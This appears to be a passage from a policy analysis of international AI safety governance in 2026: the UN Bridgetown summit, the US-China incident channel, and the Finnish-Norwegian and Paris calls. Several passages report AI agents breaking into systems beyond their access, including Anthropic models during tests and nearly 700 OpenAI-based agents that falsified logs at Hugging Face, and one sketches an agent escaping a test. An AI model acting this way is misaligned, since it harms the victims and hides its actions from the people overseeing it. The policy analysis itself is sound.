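The hosts instead issued their own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that it is a political appeal with no firm financial commitments. It does not bind the governments that attended.

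#### Who came?

Published forecasts of attendance differ. Global Issues, which carried a report by the UN's news service, put the number at about 150. Berliner Zeitung cites advance information from the UN for more than 250. People could join online, and the higher figure may include them.

The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts. It is unclear whether they came. After the summit, neither Berliner Zeitung's report nor Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) named an official from either country, even though Xinhua is China's state news agency. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government.

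Other participants are easier to confirm. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state from the United Arab Emirates, took part in a discussion on languages and culture, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. The UN had expected ministers from Norway and Finland, which had started the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September.

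#### What is in the proposed framework?

Guterres asked governments to start discussing the framework and to finish it within a year. The starting point could be agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The proposal has six main parts:

- shared safety measures
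- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that can't do these things alone

Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another. Gill added planning for harm that prevention fails to stop, perhaps through insurance or stronger national defences. Gill's version applies to AI in general, because a badly supervised system can do damage in a hospital or a benefits office even if it is far from the frontier.

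The proposal is still a list of subjects. Guterres has not specified how dangerous a model would have to be before independent evaluators examined it, who would appoint them, or what would happen if they found a serious problem. An agreement on "common approaches to testing" could mean anything from a glossary to a detailed procedure.

Funding is also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a global fund for capacity-building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the hosts named no donors. Summit participants suggested that neighbouring countries could share pools of the specialised processors that AI needs. A UN-supported network of 27 training and research centres already exists, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

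### Does inclusion buy anything besides legitimacy?

Guterres's main argument is that the UN is the only body in which the whole world is represented, which gives it the legitimacy to lead. In the same conversation in Bridgetown, he conceded that the UN and other institutions created after the Second World War are not adequately equipped for the shift of power from states to a few companies. People in Barbados have no vote in American elections and no seat at the G7, so they have more reason to obey a rule about frontier AI if their government helped write it, though that doesn't make the rule any easier to enforce.

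The practical case for inclusion seems stronger. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. They may also be unable to tell when an AI system has harmed them. Gill cited World Bank figures showing 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. An AI agent could break into a bank in a country that has no AI experts. Attackers can also use a weakly defended network abroad to attack a better-defended one, so rich countries have a selfish reason to help.

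Language testing is another example. In a brief on capacity-building published the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN panel stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the panel, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, for example, according to Berliner Zeitung. A British institute could study this, but researchers who speak the language are much more likely to notice that a safeguard has failed. Here the capacity-building that governments prefer is largely the same work as the safety work that the other groups prefer. This is less true when the money goes to data centres or general training, which may be worthwhile but won't necessarily help anyone test a model.

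Countries that import AI also have some power as customers. Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. The switch would protect against a faulty system that Barbados was using, but it wouldn't stop an agent operating from another country, so a right to compensation would matter more to the hacked bank.

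Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could decline its terms. If a hundred countries made the same demand, the developer would lose far more by refusing. A UN framework could supply the common wording, but each government would still have to write it into law or contracts. Mottley made a similar point, saying that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

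### Too slow, or too easy to ignore?

The usual objection to the UN is that 193 governments take too long to agree. About 21 and a half months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the first Dialogue. At the doubling rates in the panel's report, the software tasks that AI agents could complete would have grown between eightfold and fortyfold in that time.

Small groups can be slow too. The G7 took almost as long to open its reporting framework for AI developers. But it had adopted a code of conduct for developers within the first seven months, and the UN still has nothing comparable. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called the August resolution a timely and substantive step, partly because international agreement of any kind had become rare.

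The Assembly also doesn't have to wait for consensus. Each state has one vote, and a majority can pass a resolution over American or Chinese objections. But governments usually look for consensus because such resolutions don't bind anyone, so a defeated minority can carry on as before.

The absence of the United States and China would be a much more serious problem. According to the panel's figures, they together hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a framework that both ignored would not directly constrain most frontier development, however many other states endorsed it. Berliner Zeitung reports that Gill and a co-author, Renata Dwan, have noted that both countries stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. Gill helped organise the Bridgetown summit, so the assessment is unlikely to be hostile.

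### The case for compatible national systems

The UN replies that the framework isn't meant to be a treaty, so critics shouldn't judge it as a failed one. Gill says countries can use it to build their own safety systems. Their laws would differ, but they would share terms and use comparable tests and safeguards that work together. A country could adopt the framework whether it hosted frontier developers or only used their products, without needing Washington's permission to start.

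This reply works much better for some parts of the proposal than for others. The table separates what importing countries could do alone from what would need cooperation from developers or the governments with authority over them.

| Part of the framework | What importing countries could do alone | What they would need from developers or their home governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common terms and risk categories | Agree on them and write them into national rules | Very little |
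| Comparable tests | Test released models, including in local languages | Access to models before release |
| Incident reporting | Report attacks and failures within their borders | Reports of incidents that only the developer knows about |
| Transparency | Require information from suppliers to public bodies | Information that developers keep secret |
| Independent oversight | Check how their own institutions use AI | Access to unreleased models and internal records |

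The tasks on the left would still be worth doing. If Kenya and Chile used the same terms for a failure, each could learn from the other's reports without negotiating a treaty. With common tests, small countries wouldn't have to invent their own, and developers would face fewer conflicting demands.

But the tasks that matter most for frontier risk depend on developers. Even a well-designed national reporting system would have missed the break-ins by Anthropic's models that the victims had not noticed, unless Anthropic or the American government had reported them. Independent evaluators outside the United States would have the same difficulty with a model that a developer was using only internally.

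Governments can work on the framework at several meetings in 2027. Gill listed the second Dialogue in May, the AI summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, although the last falls just after Guterres's one-year deadline. Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to keep pushing for the framework. Governments could reasonably settle some common terms in the consultations at the second Dialogue, but early warning about dangerous models is harder. Before the September meetings, the specialists who spoke with Tanner and colleagues doubted that the Assembly would produce much substance unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on particular problems. Their examples were responding to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and reporting risks to the financial system.

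## What can the United States and China settle between themselves?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover more of the danger than a UN resolution that both ignored. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had promised to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The US government also said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has publicly explained how either arrangement would work.

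### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Diplomats and national security staff took part. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions aimed at China's AI industry. Each side published its own account afterward. Neither government announced a second round during Biden's term.

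The leaders themselves agreed on something more definite. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither government had shown any wish to let software decide on a nuclear launch, and neither could check on the other, so the commitment demanded little of them, but they had at least named a specific decision that a human must make.

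### How the 2026 deal came about

The dialogue lapsed when Trump returned to office. As before, the instruction to hold new talks came from the leaders. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming meeting as the first on AI between the two governments under Trump.

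Officials took four months to hold the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations, chaired the session in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, and China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had discussed AI before, outside the trade talks, but in practice they were starting again, this time with economic officials in charge.

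These officials had worked out much of the summit's AI deal before it opened. At meetings in New York, they discussed early warnings and sharing information about AI risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An incident line fit easily with that position because it doesn't restrict what anyone may build.

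The governments announced the result in separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. According to both, the governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

The two governments also disagreed over what to call the talks. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, and it calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This was an early case of Washington reporting an agreement that Beijing did not fully confirm, though the name itself matters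 little.

Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as risks that a formal arrangement might cover. The White House did not specify which agencies would run the channel, how they would run it or which incidents would justify using it, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would add something useful, because China does not belong to the network of government testing institutes. But Bessent's published remarks gave no start date for the channel and no procedure for alerts, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop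 Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted.

### Who does the work below the leaders?

Running the dialogue through the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He already meet regularly, have direct access to their presidents, and can take up AI without waiting for a new forum. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent told an audience in New York he had set up the dialogue at Trump's direction. That direction from Trump probably makes other departments more willing to cooperate.

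Other departments would have to cooperate, because the Treasury controls very little of what the dialogue covers. The Commerce Department runs export controls and the American testing institute, and the military decides how it uses AI. Bessent had spoken openly of differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. A Treasury official can agree that both countries should test models carefully, but people outside the Treasury would have to supply the technical knowledge.

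Trade shows how the levels can work together. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. It began operating in late September and met by video on 13 November. Its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry published an account the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Within about six months, the presidents' agreement had led to specialist talks on farm products and market access.

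The AI dialogue began at the same summit, but no comparable working group on AI has become public. Farm trade is a much easier subject, because officials have negotiated it for decades and both sides can count what they gain. Still, the farm example suggests that the two governments can build working arrangements quickly when they want to, even during a dispute over technology.

### Did the November exchange take place?

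There is no public confirmation that the United States and China held their planned dialogue on AI. The only specific date comes from *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, which said both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Officials were preparing the agenda and the list of participants, partly online, as part of the trade talks. As of 6 December, neither government was known to have published an account of such a meeting, and no results are known.

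Washington might count the Shenzhen summit of 19 November as the exchange. When the September texts came out, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) said the American wording apparently referred to the presidents' next meeting, and Bessent later said Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Chinese side seems to have had a separate session in mind. Five days after the summit, a caption in an opinion piece from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due in November.

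The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting. They have more reason to be discreet about AI incidents than about farm products. But they could announce that a meeting had happened without disclosing what anyone said, as China's commerce ministry did in September. Until one of them does, it is safest to treat the November round as unconfirmed.

Expectations were low in any case. Experts told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the meeting could succeed without a sweeping agreement. Comparing recent incidents, safety practices and views of the risks would have shown that the two sides were serious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". By that standard a short meeting of officials would have been enough, so the lack of any announcement is slightly more worrying.

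### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi spoke for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two sides' accounts of the conversation overlap on human control of AI, but American officials reported much more.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military AI | Humans should be involved in any military decisions, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | No mention of a military agreement; AI should always remain under human control |
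| Rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Chips | Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence | Not mentioned in the account of the meeting |

The evidence for the military agreement is what Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency's account, published by Global Times (2026), contains only Xi's general call for human control. Xi had used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September, so repeating it doesn't show that the two leaders agreed on anything new in Shenzhen.

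Bessent may have been describing a real agreement. He had travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, and Xi's general principle would cover weapons. The Chinese government may have agreed privately and seen no need to publish it. But because only the American side has described the promise, it commits China to very little.

Bessent's wording is also unclear. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then of AI not being autonomous in "major military actions". An army makes thousands of minor decisions a day about fuel, routes and which radar signals to ignore, and software already makes many of them. If the agreement covers them all, both countries are probably breaking it. If it covers only major actions, they need to define "major". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two countries also have to decide how much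 human participation would be enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

A human can take part in a decision without exercising any real judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warned that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is formally in control but has little time to think, and outsiders cannot tell such an approval from a carefully considered one. The nuclear statement of 2024 has the same weakness, but it at least concerns a single, rare decision that both countries already reserve for their highest leaders.

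Trump's comments on regulation are hard to reconcile. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails, and told Fox News that "we both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". In a speech at the same APEC summit, he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He may accept a private understanding with Xi while rejecting rules made in a larger body. But neither government has published a guardrail that a company would have to follow.

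### What would a working incident channel need?

If an American developer's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Shanghai hospital's network, several people would have to act quickly and in the right order for the channel to help.

**The developer has to tell its own government.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June doesn't create such a system. A company also has to know what its agents did, and a duty to report within an hour would be of little use if the company needed a week to find out. In the Hugging Face break-in, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into the platform and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting that VOA cites.

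**The two governments have to agree on a threshold for warning each other.** Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Shanghai example, Triolo's trigger would lead to a warning as soon as someone found the agent, while Chan's might not lead to one until the hospital's systems had failed. The lower threshold gives more time to react, but it could also produce so many alerts that nobody reads them, and each would embarrass the country that sent it.

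The governments could use both, sending routine messages between specialists about unauthorised access and making urgent calls about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggests that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear weapons control systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Triolo expects the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an office open only from nine to five would be closed for the whole of the other side's working day. The staff would need to understand the models and know whom to call at a hospital, a bank or a power company. A finance minister's office can pass on a message but lacks the expertise to tell a hospital's engineers how to shut the agent out.

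**Both sides have to protect what they learn.** An alert may expose a weakness in the victim's network or show what an unreleased model can do, and either would interest the other country's intelligence services. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two governments handle such information. They could limit the first message to what the victim urgently needs: the affected systems, whether the agent is still active, and how to block it. Details about the model could wait or stay private.

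Even a well-run channel would leave a problem of trust. Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, but the victim may see the same intrusion in both cases. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent, and one that had suffered an accident might not be believed. Routine contact before a crisis would help a great deal, because a Chinese official who had already received several accurate warnings from the same American office would have more reason to believe the next one.

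The channel would also do less about attacks by criminals, which Bessent wanted it to cover. If a gang downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may not know how the gang is using it. A rule requiring developers to report incidents would not apply to the gang, so the governments would have to share what their police and cybersecurity agencies find.

At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). If an AI system on a warship fired by mistake, officers would need a military line more than the one for runaway software agents.

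### The case for a two-power track

The strongest argument for direct talks is that the two countries have most of the computing power behind frontier AI. A G7 agreement leaves out China, and a UN resolution may win over neither country.

Two governments can also decide quickly. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel four months after Trump and Xi's mandate, less time than the General Assembly spent on the terms of a scientific panel. But they agreed only that the channel should exist, and more than two months later there was still no public sign that it was working.

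Secrecy helps as well. Officials can discuss a weakness in a power grid with one foreign government more safely than with 192. They can also admit a mistake without having to defend it in public. But outsiders can't judge whether the talks are useful, or even whether the November round happened.

These advantages may matter little if the relationship between the two countries limits what they can agree on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reasons to hold back. McGuire still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. His assessment seems fair, since the two governments are much more likely to agree on a hotline than on a limit to what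 their companies may build.

### Friendship between presidents

Relations between Trump and Xi were unusually warm in 2026. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

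That helps somewhat now but will become a problem when either man leaves office. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 did not continue under the next American president. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that don't need a president to settle every dispute. The AI track is still far from that, since its only known meeting of officials took place in the week of a summit and its channel has no known staff.

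### Do chip controls spoil the talks?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. These companies had been able to rent computing power abroad that they could not buy at home. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

The United States had also just signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, to protect the AI supply chain from theft and hostile use. China's foreign ministry replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026).

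The controls did not stop the presidents from meeting, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. No public evidence connects the controls to the silence over the November round, but the controls may still affect what the two sides are willing to say. A Chinese official who expects Washington to use any information to tighten its controls has a good reason not to describe an accident at a Chinese laboratory. Bessent has also given American officials a reason for caution by calling Chinese models "dangerous" and blaming them for AI-based cyberattacks.

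Bessent argues that competition has nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of military operations. In principle that is right, since two rivals can both benefit from avoiding an accidental war. The subjects are harder to separate in practice, because He Lifeng and Bessent negotiate AI in talks that also cover tariffs, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If either side walks out over chips or tariffs, the AI meetings will stop too. A separate group of technical staff, allowed to keep talking during a trade dispute, would reduce that risk. The presidents would have to authorise it, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

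### What about everyone else?

A channel between Washington and Beijing would exclude other countries that face AI incidents. Australia, for example, reported that an agent built on OpenAI's technology had breached a government health data portal. Neither power promises in the published texts to pass on warnings. An American ally might expect to hear from Washington, but a country without close ties to either power could not count on a warning.

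China says its talks with the United States support global governance and a central role for the UN. At Geneva in 2024, its delegation called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and said China would work with the United States and others towards a framework with wide support. When the foreign ministry announced the new dialogue in May 2026, it spoke of the "common welfare of the international community". Trump, however, has rejected global regulation outright, so Washington seems to want the bilateral talks instead of a UN process.

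American and Chinese officials could still agree on what counts as a serious AI incident without revealing secrets or accepting anyone's oversight. If they published the definition, other governments could use it in their own reporting systems or propose it at the UN.

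## Can a coalition act without the United States and China?

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of other governments issued two calls on AI without waiting for the United States and China to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in New York on 21 September. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of either text.

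### What the two texts contain

The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted companies to test every model before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and make expertise and trusted testing available in every region. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution to set standards, enable verification and respond when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But that agency's inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted, so an AI version would need American and Chinese consent to inspect the most important laboratories.

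The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not ask for a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for one that month.

The Paris Call has three commitments. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and set up a public store of testing methods and tools. Under the second, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage abroad. The third is about sharing warnings of serious cyber incidents and of AI systems escaping control. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

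| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes promises | Nobody; leaders make requests of companies, governments and UN members | Governments, companies and researchers |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers will have a way to stop models within their control |
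| Incidents | Shared reporting | Common categories, rapid alerts and whistleblower channels |
| New body | UN members should explore an institution | Signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The wording on testing is probably softer because the companies had to agree to it in November, whereas in September leaders were telling them what to do. The Paris text goes further in one respect, because its promise to shut models down covers training and a company's internal use. A rule about releases could easily miss incidents like the break-ins disclosed in July, which happened during tests. However, the phrase "within their control" excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. For those copies, the developers only acknowledge the risk that someone will remove the safeguards.

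### Who signed, and who only attended?

The number of signatories depends on the date and sometimes on who was counting.

| Date in 2026 | Call for Control | Paris Call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | – |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | – |
| 9 November | – | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups |
| 10 November | – | Nine states, nine companies |
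| Shortly before 23 November | 32 states and the Commission | 17 states, ten developers |

The first list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names because both Stubb and his prime minister signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) is the source for the figure of 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice. Gill, the UN envoy, gave the November totals before the Bridgetown summit, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

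The early signatories of the Call for Control included Germany, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa. Britain, France, the United States and China did not join at the launch, according to Hindustan Times.

France then built its own coalition, largely from the same countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, all of which except France had signed in September. The more novel signatories were companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere and four smaller developers (Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The civil society signatories were LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's research organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

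The French presidency described the Paris declaration as the first to contain company commitments towards a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This is true only in the narrow sense that companies and governments signed the same text. Companies had already made safety pledges in Seoul two years earlier, but in a separate text from the one governments signed.

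It is unclear whether Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone signed on the day. Their leaders attended but are missing from the Canadian list. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, includes all three and omits Sakana AI. The three countries may have signed after the meeting, or the Dutch compiler may have confused participants with signatories. That evening, Stanciuc (2026) still counted six states in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The wording also varies slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the subjects that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

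The American position is clearer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Google and Meta didn't sign either, and xAI is on neither list. NDTV (2026) reports that Macron still wrote that he had secured commitments "from everyone".

### Can they make safety a condition of sale?

A government can regulate what a company sells to its citizens even if it can't regulate the company's laboratory. Macron has proposed doing this for AI models used by children. He told the newspaper *Les Echos* that companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before children could use their models, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He wanted to make this a European regulation, press the Americans, Canadians and others to copy it, and so begin to regulate frontier AI. He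 repeated the demand for certification six days later, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026).

As reported, Macron's condition covers models for children, not the Paris Call's principles as a whole. The EU would have to extend it, since France can't close the European single market by itself. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September call, but the Commission is on neither of the early Paris lists. The EU has the legal means, since its AI Act lets the Commission fine the providers of general-purpose models and restrict their sale.

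Whether a threat to use that power would work depends on how much each side would lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 20 in the coalition's market and that meeting the safety conditions would cost it 3. It should comply if it expects a ban otherwise. But if a ban would cost the coalition's businesses 15 in lost productivity and bring only 5 in extra safety, the coalition would be worse off for carrying out its threat, so the developer could reasonably ignore it. If those businesses could switch to a nearly equivalent model and lose only 4, the ban would become worthwhile and the threat believable.

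On this reasoning, Europe's bargaining power depends partly on having decent alternatives to American models. A threat to refuse those models is also weaker when Europeans are asking for more access to them. In June, after the American ban, Macron pleaded with Washington to let Europeans use Anthropic's newest models. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he called the American decision "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI as insurance.

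Market rules also do little about a model that its developer uses only internally. A company could delay its European launch and continue training. The EU could require developers to provide information about a model's development as a condition of selling it later, but it would have much less leverage over a developer that never intended to sell the model in Europe.

### Testing without Washington

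The coalition has expertise in testing. Eight of the ten members of the international network of government testing institutes had backed at least one of the two calls, all but the United States and South Korea. This count uses the early lists and treats Britain and Japan as signatories in Paris. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute at the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews (2026), and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi pointed to Japan's institute. She also stressed that countries could choose different ways of monitoring models.

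Countries with different rules can still share tests. Canada could examine a model's ability to help with cyberattacks while Kenya tested its safeguards in Swahili, and each could use the other's results if they had agreed on a format. The institutes don't need the US government's approval to do this with any model they can buy. For countries with few specialists, this may be the most useful part of the Paris Call, if someone builds and maintains the public store of results. The signatories said the existing network could help but didn't make anyone responsible for the work.

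Tests can delay a dangerous release only if testers have access to the model beforehand. In Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets them continue much as before. If the White House again asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain, as it did in September before changing its mind, a company could comply and still argue that it had kept its Paris promise.

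### Can middle powers buy or build their way to influence?

Governments and large firms also influence developers through what they buy. A hospital system could insist on independent test results before signing a contract, and a bank could require prompt notice of security incidents. Such terms, like the conditions of sale that Mottley wanted, would have more influence on developers if several countries adopted them.

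So far France has used purchasing mainly to promote European suppliers. Macron told businesses in early December that Europeans would remain consumers of American or Chinese products unless they adopted European ones, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). The day before, he and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten hosted a meeting in Paris where eight European groups, including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral, promised joint projects ranging from computing capacity to car design, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The projects don't include common safety conditions for buying frontier models.

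The research on middle powers is more ambitious. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is about what it calls "bridge powers", capable countries other than the two leaders. It recommends that they:

- attract leading researchers back from abroad with a shared project and enough money
- pool specialised data and the work of cleaning and labelling it
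- share computing infrastructure, including for the expensive first stage of training
- bet on research directions that don't depend on matching American or Chinese scale

The blueprint also argues that there is a market for reliable AI, because industries such as finance and health care need to be able to control and trust a system before they can use it widely. This is the more convincing part, because these industries already pay for reliability in other equipment, and their purchases could reward careful developers.

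The suggestion that bridge powers could reach and then surpass the frontier is speculative. No such group has trained a leading model together, and the partners would have to agree on where to put the computers, who may use the model and who pays when costs rise. They also start far behind the United States and China in computing power.

Macron wants to mobilise about €50 billion over five years and give Mistral a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028. But he admitted in December that it is very hard to advance without the American chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. A European model trained on American chips would make Europe less dependent on the United States for models, but still dependent on it for chips.

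A new frontier developer could also make AI less safe. It adds to the competition that makes companies hurry, and governments may be reluctant to impose strict rules on a developer they have funded. But a public project could share its test results and accept outside inspection more readily than a private company would. Which effect is larger would depend on the terms governments attached to the money.

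### Moving the agenda

A small coalition can most easily change what larger bodies discuss. On the day Stubb and Støre launched their call, Guterres urged member states to explore the international institution it proposed, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In November the Paris signatories said their own call built on it, and Gill said both calls added momentum for Bridgetown. Burnham planned to take the subject to the G20.

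The coalition deserves only part of the credit. Guterres had supported new UN bodies on AI for years, the summer's break-ins had alarmed governments everywhere, and several AI companies published safety proposals in September. But when 20 countries asked for an institution, they gave him a proposal to welcome that wasn't simply his own.

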